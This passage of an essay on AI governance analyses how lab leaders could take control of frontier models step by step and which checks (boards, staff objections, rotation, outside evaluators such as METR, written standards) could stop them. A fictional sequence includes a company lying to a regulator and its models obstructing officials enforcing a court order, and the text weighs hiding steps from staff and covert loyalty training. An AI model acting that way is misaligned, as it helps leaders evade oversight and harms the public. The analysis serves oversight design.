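California's SB 53 goes further than most. A large developer's published safety framework must explain how the company governs internal use and protects the weights of unreleased models, according to Latham & Watkins. The company must also send summaries of its risk assessments on internal use to the state every three months or on another schedule, according to a California Legislature analysis. These summaries give officials some information about unreleased models, but they only have to cover catastrophic risks. A company could therefore comply without disclosing that only its chief executive had access to its best model.

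The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service "for own use", and Stix and colleagues think this wording could cover internal deployment. Developers that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to tell EU regulators how they have used a model, including to develop or oversee other models. They generally have to report this only when they put the model on the European market, which may be long after staff began using it.

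Other industries have stricter rules about products that are not yet on sale. Before an American company can test-market a new chemical, it must show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum number of people who will be exposed to it. Stix and colleagues recommend something similar for AI labs: before using a model internally, a lab would write a system card, set rules for who may use the model and for what, and appoint a board to oversee those decisions. The board would be a much weaker safeguard against a power grab if the chief executive could overrule it.

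Amodei announced in the same November essay that Anthropic would voluntarily limit one internal use of its models. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This gives staff a short time to find problems before they use the model to help build its successor. The announced wait covers only capabilities research, so it would not stop a leader from using the model for something else on the first day. Because the wait is exactly 14 days, employees who know when a model was ready can tell whether the company waited.

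## Whether any single step would alarm enough staff

Employees can check compliance with a rule as exact as Anthropic's 14-day wait. Leaders who wanted to avoid alarming their staff would prefer changes that are harder to check, and under premise 1 they could carry out a whole power grab that way. Premise 3, that no step looks alarming, depends on this being possible.

### A sequence of eight changes

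The company below is fictional, and its managers can give an ordinary reason for each change.

| Change | Reason given | Could leaders make it smaller? | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive can use the best internal model without logs | Confidential work on mergers and staffing | Yes, one project at a time | A few system administrators |
| Access to that model falls from 300 people to 20 | Preventing theft | Yes, one team at a time | Everyone who loses access |
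| Changes to the model's training need one approval instead of three | Speed | Partly, by going from three to two first | The training team |
| AI systems take over most testing and monitoring | Cost | Yes, one task at a time | The staff they replace |
| The board gets a summary instead of full test results | Directors have too much to read | Yes, a few pages at a time | Directors and the staff who prepare their papers |
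| The board votes to restore a second approval, and the chief executive ignores it | A delay would let a rival catch up | No, though he could stall | Directors and a few executives |
| The company tells a regulator that two people still approve every training change | The arrangement is temporary, and the truth might leak | No, though it could leave things out | The lawyers and managers who write the report |
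| The company's models obstruct officials who are enforcing a court order | Protecting company property | No | Possibly only the chief executive |

Leaders can change access, staffing and paperwork almost as gradually as they like, but defying a board, lying to a regulator and turning models against a court are not matters of degree. For example, the statement that two people approve every training change is either true or false. Premise 1 therefore holds for most of this sequence but fails near the end, and premise 3 also fails for anyone who sees those last changes.

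A leader can make it unclear whether he has crossed some of these lines. Instead of refusing to restore the second approval, he could ask lawyers whether the vote was valid, promise to comply next quarter, or name a loyal subordinate as the second approver. Hungary's government did something similar when it obeyed a European ruling on its judges but kept most of the new court presidents.

He might also never have to cross the lines. Once the board reads only summaries, he controls the best model with little scrutiny, and if nobody challenges him, he has nothing to defy. Directors and regulators can make him either comply or openly refuse by asking for something specific by a set date, such as a list by Friday of everyone who approved last week's training change.

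### Hiding or postponing the steps that leaders cannot divide

People tend to object to clear breaks from what came before. Milgram's participants refused most often at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out, and South Korea's parliament voted down martial law within hours. But those people could see what was happening, and the changes that are hardest to split into small steps are also among the easiest to hide. In the fictional company, hundreds of employees would know that they had lost access to a model, while perhaps a dozen would know that the chief executive had ignored the board.

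A lie to a regulator might be harder to keep secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which examines how countries could check each other's compliance with AI treaties, lists the employees who would know about a false declaration. They include the people who ordered it and the researchers and engineers who worked on the declared activity and could notice that the description was wrong. But those researchers and engineers would first have to read the declaration, and California keeps companies' reports on the risks of internal models confidential.

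A leader could also put off the steps that can't be split into smaller ones until AI systems had replaced the people who might refuse. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that as strong hacking abilities spread, the smallest coalition that could cause targeted political disruption "shrinks considerably". But the leader does not fully control the timing, because a board vote or a regulator's questions may come while he still needs hundreds of engineers.

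### The arithmetic of many observers

The figures here are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose each informed employee has a 0.5% chance of raising an alarm at each of ten steps, and nobody's decision affects anybody else's. With *n* informed employees, the chance of at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.995¹⁰ⁿ

The chance that someone notices is 22% with five people, about 63% with 20, and over 99.9% with 200. On these numbers, a gradual power grab would almost never escape notice at a company that kept a few hundred people informed.

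Real colleagues' reactions are correlated, however, because they hear the same explanation for each change. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the whole workforce accepts the official explanations throughout, in which case nobody raises an alarm. Otherwise, each employee has a 1.25% chance of raising an alarm at each step, which keeps the average at 0.5%. With 20 people, the chance of at least one alarm is now 37%, and with 200 it is 40%. Informing 180 more people hardly helps, because in the 60% case the explanations satisfy them too.

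Employees also have shared reasons to keep quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that they may censor themselves when a product release or a rise in the company's value rewards them all. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) says that insiders may feel torn between their values and their loyalty.

### When the most sensitive people leave first

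An average also hides large differences between people. Suppose 20 of 200 employees have a 4.1% chance of raising an alarm at each step, and the other 180 have a 0.1% chance. The average is still 0.5%, and ten steps would produce about ten alarms. If those 20 resign before the sequence starts, the company loses a tenth of its staff, and the expected number of alarms falls from ten to 1.8.

A resignation can serve as a warning, especially if the person explains it in public. But each person can resign only once, and the colleagues who remain have one fewer ally when the next change comes. A leader could cause such resignations without pushing anybody out, perhaps just by making the company a place where the most scrupulous people no longer wanted to work.

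### Why one alarm may not be enough

Suppose leaders would back down only if at least five people objected to the same step. If each of 200 employees independently has a 0.5% chance of objecting to a given step, that step draws one objection on average. The chance that any of the ten steps draws five or more is about 3.5%. If leaders instead made the whole change at once, and each employee had a 5% chance of objecting, the chance of five or more objections would be about 97%.

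Small steps can therefore protect a leader even if nobody's sense of what is normal shifts, because they spread the same number of objections over a longer period. Staff could undo this advantage if everyone who objected stayed at the company and found the others. Their number would then reach five by the tenth step in about 97% of cases. So it matters whether employees have somewhere to share their concerns, and whether leaders can close it.

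### The cost of false alarms

Honest companies also restrict access, cut approvals and automate jobs, so employees who objected more readily would raise more false alarms. If 200 employees at an honest company were just as likely to object, ten such changes would produce about ten alarms there too, and the board could not learn anything about its chief executive from an alarm. Making everyone twice as likely to object would only double the number of alarms.

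False alarms take time to investigate and can damage the reputation of leaders who have done nothing wrong. Colleagues may start to ignore whoever raises them, and leaders may respond by telling staff less. Rewarding successful whistleblowers could add to the false alarms by tempting employees to invent allegations, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes.

Honest chief executives often restrict access to a model, but they seldom ignore a board vote or lie to a regulator. An employee whose colleagues will listen to only one or two serious complaints should probably save them for acts as rare as the last two, and ask ordinary questions about more common steps. But the employee may never learn of the rarer acts.

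### Google's military contracts

Google's staff have protested against military work several times since 2018, with very different results. These protests are useful evidence of how many people object to a change they dislike and whether their objections make any difference. None of these cases was a power grab, though, and a company that sells to an elected government's armed forces is not escaping that government's checks.

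Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Gizmodo's *Google employees resign in protest against Pentagon contract* (2018) reports that nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to withdraw from the project and adopt a policy against future military contracts. About a dozen resigned, according to Common Dreams' *A Dozen Google Employees Resign Over Pentagon Drone Contract* (2018). Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* reports that two weeks later, Google announced it would not seek another Maven contract after the current one expired in 2019, and promised new ethical principles. Those principles ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms.

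On 4 February 2025 Google removed both prohibitions. Some staff mocked the decision on an internal message board, and the Alphabet Workers Union criticised it, but no protest on the scale of 2018 followed. Such a sharp change to a written rule should have been easy to recognize, but it was harder to resist because it gave no employee a task to refuse. It also removed a promise that staff could have cited in the next dispute.

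That dispute came in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The signers warned that AI systems "can centralize power" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*). DeepMind's British staff also began trying to unionize, which would create the first union at a leading AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google kept the deal and told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

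Google had roughly twice as many employees in 2026 as in 2018, so the share who signed fell from around 5% to less than 1%. Staff may have grown used to military work, as premise 2 would predict. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company seemed to hope people had moved on and would treat this as "the new normal". But the researcher also said many colleagues did not know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs and the prospect of automation had weakened staff too. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing them.

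These other explanations are strong enough that the fall in signatures is poor evidence of a moving baseline. Many of the people who objected were neither confused nor complacent. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) recounts how he posted about it in a discussion channel and privately asked the people who responded with a heart to sign a petition. About 250 people signed within a day or two. Senior managers kept assuring him that Google would not agree to such terms. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on military contracts and sent it to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy staff. As far as Turner could tell, they never evaluated it. He learned from a Signal group at 11:45 one night that Google had signed the deal.

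Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, but might listen to ten people it could hardly replace, or even to one. He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in court, but there is no sign that he threatened to resign over Google's own contract. Dean left the company that August, and nothing public links his departure to the contract. If Turner was right about leverage, the number of informed engineers might matter less than whether one chief scientist is willing to resign.

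The contract may also have left Google's staff with only one chance to object, when the company signed it, instead of one for each new use. Turner argues that a company that permits every lawful use will not learn what the military does with its model, so its staff will get no further warnings.

Public attention seems to have helped staff at OpenAI. The company's Pentagon deal caused dissent among employees, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Nobody can separate the employees' influence from the customers', but Google's less publicised deal met less resistance and stayed in place.

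Several of Google's strongest critics have now left, so they cannot object from inside to the next contract. Turner resigned, and so did a director who said that management had "lost its moral compass", as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, had already tried to start a discussion of Google's cloud contract with Israel, but a senior manager refused to put it on a team meeting's agenda and moderators deleted some of the articles she shared. She stopped working after the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with a wave of other AI researchers who have quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity.

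Liguori also took a legal risk by speaking out, because Google's staff had signed agreements never to disparage the company, even after leaving. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a Google executive told British staff in November that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it. Google also said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026).

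### The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023

The largest staff revolt at an AI lab supported a chief executive against his board. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Even the company's management learned of it from the public announcement, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman. Altman was reinstated within days.

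Conditions for staff to act together against Altman's dismissal were unusually good, and a gradual power grab would offer none of the same advantages. Everybody learned of the dismissal at about the same time, and the obvious remedy was to reinstate him. Microsoft was ready to hire them, so they could credibly threaten to leave at little risk to themselves. They also stood to gain from a planned share sale that his removal had put in doubt.

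The revolt is good evidence that a sudden step can unite a workforce in three days, but it also gives reason to doubt that staff would enforce a board's authority. Most employees were alarmed by the directors' use of a power they legally held. If the fictional chief executive ignored his board's vote, employees who trusted him might take his side and see the vote as the attack on the company. OpenAI's directors made staff more likely to side against them by explaining almost nothing. A board that expected defiance would need to show staff its evidence before the chief executive could give his own account.

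### How rapid progress changes the steps

Fast AI progress may force a leader to take larger steps. If his lab will be ahead of its rivals for only six months, he cannot spread a power grab over three years. In the earlier baseline model, a leader could avoid alarm with 20 steps of 5. With six monthly steps, each would have to be about 17 to reach the same total, and the first would alarm the employee.

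But large steps may not stand out at a company that is already changing quickly. Staff whose teams are reorganised every month, and whose tasks are passing to AI systems, may see a big change in who controls the models as part of the same upheaval. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, lists the speed of AI progress among the factors that make a coup more likely.

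Fast progress also leaves staff less time to respond once they recognize a problem. WorldCom's auditors needed about four weeks to go from their first real clue to public disclosure, and they had access to the ledger. Turner had two months and failed. Suppose employees need three months to turn a suspicion into an organized refusal, and AI systems can do their work six months after the chief executive first defies the board. The employees then have time to stop him. If AI progress is three times as fast, those six months become two, and their refusal comes a month after he stops needing them.

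## Newcomers, outside reviewers and rotation as correctives

Staff who need three months to organise a refusal won't start until somebody becomes suspicious. If long-serving employees have got used to each change, a lab could bring in people who have not, such as new hires, staff from another team or outside reviewers. It could also keep a written record of how things used to work.

People who still judge by the original standard can correct drift only if they can see what leaders are doing and have enough standing for their objections to matter. Leon Ray, the engineer who called the shuttle's joint design unacceptable in 1977, judged it by the original standard and knew the test results, but nobody seems to have answered his memos.

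### Newcomers who take the present as normal

In a one-page essay in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and does the same. The profession can therefore miss a huge decline even if every scientist remembers his own career perfectly. Pauly thought old anecdotes could help, such as the complaint of a colleague's grandfather that bluefin tuna kept getting caught in his mackerel nets in the 1920s.

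Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found this pattern in 2005 when they surveyed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. Few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although older people in the same communities had caught them.

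A fast-growing lab could lose its old baseline in a few years. If a lab doubles its workforce every year while a fifth of its existing staff leave, only about 6% of employees after three years will have been there the whole time. With the same turnover and no growth, the share would be about half.

New hires may also bring stricter norms. An engineer from a bank may expect two people to approve every sensitive change and be surprised that one is enough. But labs recruit heavily from each other, and someone from a rival with the same habits would notice nothing odd.

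### How long an inherited norm lasts

Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell (1961) tested whether a group can pass on an arbitrary norm after everyone who started it has left. Participants sat in a dark room and estimated how far a point of light moved. The light was stationary, but a still light seems to drift in the dark, and people judging alone estimated that it moved about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell planted confederates who called out estimates of around 16 inches, and the real participants followed them. They then replaced the group's members one at a time, so each newcomer heard the estimates of people already in the group.

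The inflated estimates lasted four or five generations after the last confederate left. By then, they had drifted back to roughly what people saw on their own. Jacobs and Campbell had expected the norm to last longer.

The result supports both views of newcomers. Each one mostly adopted the group's norm but also moved it slightly towards what he saw for himself, and through these small shifts the norm disappeared without anybody deciding to abandon it. New staff at an AI lab might change a norm more slowly or not at all. The participants kept seeing something close to 4 inches, whereas an engineer sees nothing in his first week that indicates how much authority a chief executive ought to have.

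Convenient norms may also last longer. In a similar 1971 experiment, Karl Weick and David Gilfillan taught groups either an easy or a needlessly hard strategy for a number game. As new members replaced old ones, the groups gradually dropped the hard strategy but kept the easy one for all 11 generations. A rule that lets one person approve what used to take three is convenient for everyone who works under it, so it may also survive staff turnover.

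### When groups listen to newcomers

Hoon-Seok Choi and John Levine (2004) had a newcomer suggest a different strategy to a small team working on a simulated air-surveillance task. Teams were more likely to accept the suggestion if they had just failed, and if the researchers had assigned their old strategy instead of letting them choose it. Leading AI labs have been very successful with practices they chose themselves, so this evidence suggests they would be unreceptive to newcomers' suggestions.

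Kane, Argote and Levine (2005) found that groups more readily adopted a better way of working from a newcomer who seemed to share their larger group identity. This is awkward for a lab that wants a fresh view, because staff would most readily believe people who already resemble them.

A newcomer can help without persuading anyone. Katherine Phillips and colleagues (2009) asked groups of three students from the same fraternity or sorority to solve a murder mystery, and added a fourth person after five minutes. Groups joined by someone from a different house found the culprit 60% of the time, compared with 29% for groups joined by one of their own. The outsiders' presence made the existing members examine their disagreements more carefully, even when the outsiders brought no new ideas. The groups with outsiders were also less confident in their answers, so members might wrongly conclude that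 the newcomer had made things worse.

New employees would have to speak up soon after joining. In the earlier model, suppose a lab's leaders have 40 units of unchecked control, a new hire is used to 0, and a gap of more than 10 alarms him. If he gets used to a quarter of the remaining gap each month, it no longer alarms him after five months. A lab could ask new staff after a few weeks to write down whatever surprised them about who can approve what, and send the answers to the board without names. This would take little effort, but a new hire with unvested equity and no allies has good reasons to write something bland.

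### Rotating staff and auditors

Governments often rotate officials in posts prone to corruption. The economist Klaus Abbink (2004) used an experimental game to test whether rotation reduces bribery. One player could send money to another, who played the official and could then make a decision that benefited the briber and harmed the other participants. When Abbink matched players with new partners every round instead of keeping them in fixed pairs, bribes fell by almost half, and harmful decisions resulting from bribery fell by about two-thirds.

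A briber cannot sue an official who takes the money and does nothing, so bribery depends on trust, which takes time to build. A chief executive who wants improper favours from an engineer needs the same kind of trust. If the lab rotated engineers through the job, he would have to start again with somebody who had no earlier approvals to defend. Suppose each new engineer has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one of five successive engineers refuses is then 41%, compared with 10% for a single engineer who keeps agreeing after the first time. The comparison with Abbink's bribery game is imperfect because his officials met a different briber each round, whereas the engineers would all face the same chief executive.

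Research on company auditors is less encouraging. To keep auditors from growing too comfortable with a client, American law requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years, and the European Union generally requires large companies to change the whole firm after ten, with some extensions. However, Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent reporting was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a company, and found no sign that it became more likely in long relationships. The large audit firms that the US Government Accountability Office surveyed in 2003 expected a forced change to raise the cost of the first year's audit by more than 20%. They had a commercial interest in saying so, but a new auditor does have a lot to learn about a company.

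Clive Lennox and colleagues (2014) found better results for rotating audit partners in China. Auditors required more corrections to companies' accounts in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner probably took more care because a successor would soon see his work. If so, labs could benefit from an expected handover even if the new person finds nothing.

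AI labs would lose more expertise than most companies by rotating staff, since few engineers understand a particular training system well enough to notice an odd change. Rotation could also help a leader hide an escalation. If the leader takes 20 steps, one each quarter, an engineer who holds the job for a year sees only four of them. Staggered postings and a written log of every exception would preserve some memory of the earlier steps.

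### Outside review in nuclear power and at NASA

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. Its teams include experienced staff from other companies and visit each plant roughly every two years. Their reports are confidential, which makes plant workers more willing to talk, but the plants' insurer uses INPO's ratings to set premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained that rivals cooperate because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

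INPO's criticism did not always work. During the 1980s it repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. Federal regulators shut the plant in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism of the management to the company's board, and the top executives soon left. The peer reviewers had found the problem well before the regulator acted, but they needed the regulator's power to get the company to change.

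NASA tried to give its own reviewers more independence after the loss of Columbia. The accident board had recommended a technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's engineering requirements, decide on every waiver and be funded separately from the shuttle programme. NASA created one under its chief engineer. In June 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both declined to approve the next launch because foam might break off again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. They did not appeal, and the flight returned safely.

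This was an improvement on 1986, when the most senior officials never learned that engineers had objected, because Griffin heard the objection and had to answer for overruling it. But a reviewer who reports to the head of an organisation is of little use when that person is the source of the problem.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's outside reviewers can see only what the company chooses to show them, which has varied considerably. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For a short assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and one interview. The work was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the text.

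METR had less information for its October 2026 review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any of the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and its feedback led to only minor changes.

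Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was probably low, mainly because of limits on what the models could do rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They could not rule out misalignment, called Anthropic's evidence on it "far from adequate", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than that report would suggest to an employee or journalist.

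METR had much more access for its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, but the company's redactions hid most of the best evidence from readers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The deeper access therefore improved METR's judgement more than it helped others check it.

METR does find mistakes. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR noticed that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and thought the report's evidence did not support its conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of newer evidence. METR has reached a similar overall verdict in each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The risk may really have been low each time, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR publicly told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous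 to use.

### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have desks and equipment at the company and can use its internal tools, though Anthropic may still require some redactions. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

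The arrangement follows a proposal made in September by Dario Amodei, who cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and is socially too close to the labs. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

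Gyges is right about authority, since a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. But an evaluator without authority can still tell the public, the board or other employees something they did not know, as METR did about Anthropic's monitoring.

The banking precedent also suggests that evaluators' sense of what is normal can shift. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks they supervised and were reluctant to speak up. Evaluators who work alongside a lab's engineers for two years may come to share the engineers' standards. Rotating the evaluators would help, and the lab would lose none of its own expertise.

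In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for American legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI improving itself, and pacing. Amodei also warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The main weakness of the present arrangement is that the company can end it, and a law could remove that power.

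Barkett and colleagues had gone further in September, calling for outside evaluators who can get access without a developer's cooperation, are funded independently of the developer, and can publish their own findings. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents independently of the airlines and the aviation regulator and publishes its findings in full. But the board usually investigates after a crash, and an evaluator who started work after a successful power grab would be too late.

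The evaluators would also have to check whether leaders were escaping control. In his September proposal, Amodei asked them to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models and training processes are aligned, but he did not ask for this check. The closest item in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is a claim that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low. That category could include a leader secretly training a model to be loyal to him.

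Outside reviewers would find it easier to check leaders' formal powers than their models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outsiders cannot yet verify much. But an evaluator can read approval records to find out how many people approved last week's training changes. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than reviews of single models, and these assessments could also cover leaders' formal powers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator who knows all four companies can notice that one has become unusual, but not that all four have drifted together.

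### Written standards that stay put

A dated document records a lab's original standard, even if staff later get used to departures from it. If a lab wrote in 2026 that three people must approve any change to a model's training objectives, an employee who joins in 2029 can compare that rule with the practice he sees.

A reviewer has to compare the present with several years ago. Suppose leaders' control rises by 4 units a quarter and a rise of 10 would alarm him. He will see nothing alarming if he compares each quarter with the last, but over three years he would see a rise of 48. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its safety policy since the previous risk report, including new thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The list is useful, but a reader would have to combine several such lists to see how far the policy had moved since 2023.

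Barkett and colleagues propose doing this systematically as part of their test for normalization. If deviance is becoming normal, the language of successive versions should grow more permissive and the exceptions for competition more entrenched, whereas labs that are learning would be expected to clarify or strengthen their thresholds.

Fixed rules can be bad rules, especially in a field that changes this quickly. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise to slow down unilaterally and for adopting a second framework that, by his account, has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility, as described in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That argument is reasonable for tests for dangerous capabilities. It would be weaker for limits on the chief executive's own powers, because the reasons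 for requiring a second person's approval still apply when the models improve.

A lab could therefore let its technical thresholds change while fixing a few limits on its leaders in advance, such as who can alter a model's goals or use the model without logging. The record would also list every exception leaders had asked for and how many times they had extended each one.

Barkett and colleagues also want companies to record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship. Boisjoly's memo and the emails from two OpenAI employees about monitoring were already in writing, but nobody who read them had both the power to stop the work and a duty to reply.

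### When leaders control hiring, access and assignments

All these correctives are easier to defeat when leaders want to defeat them:

| Corrective | What leaders could do | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Hire loyal people, or give new staff narrow tasks | Someone chosen by the board interviews new staff |
| Rotation | Move whoever has begun to ask questions | A schedule fixed in advance, with exceptions reported to the board |
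| Outside reviewers | Pick a friendly one, narrow the questions or end the access | A legal right of access, and someone else choosing and paying the reviewers |
| Written standards | Rewrite or reinterpret them | Dated copies held outside the company |

Newcomers are probably the weakest protection against a deliberate power grab. Leaders decide whom to hire and what new hires see, and a lab that replaces its researchers with AI systems may stop hiring people. The AI systems that replace them would have whatever idea of normal their training gave them. In Anthropic's August report, Claude, the company's model, reviews Anthropic's own risk assessment. An older model would at least not get used to gradual changes, since its weights stay the same, but the company controls its instructions and can stop running it.

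Rotation could make matters worse, because a leader who controls assignments can remove an engineer who has grown suspicious and present the move as good practice. It is most useful where the leader cannot choose the timing or the replacement.

Written standards hold up better because leaders cannot change copies held outside the company. WorldCom's budget group could rewrite the line-cost budget after the fact because the company itself held the original. If the outside auditors had kept a copy and compared it with the revised budget, the change would have been hard to explain. But a copy in a regulator's files helps only if someone checks it against how the company works now.

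The strongest safeguard would combine an old written standard with an outside reviewer who has a legal right to an answer. Each quarter, the reviewer could ask who can change the best model's training, who can use that model without being logged, and what exceptions the company has made since a fixed date. A leader who had abandoned the old limits would then have to admit it, refuse to answer or lie, and he cannot refuse or lie gradually. He might still deceive a reviewer who relied on his summaries, so the reviewer would need to see the access records directly and talk to the record keepers without a manager present.
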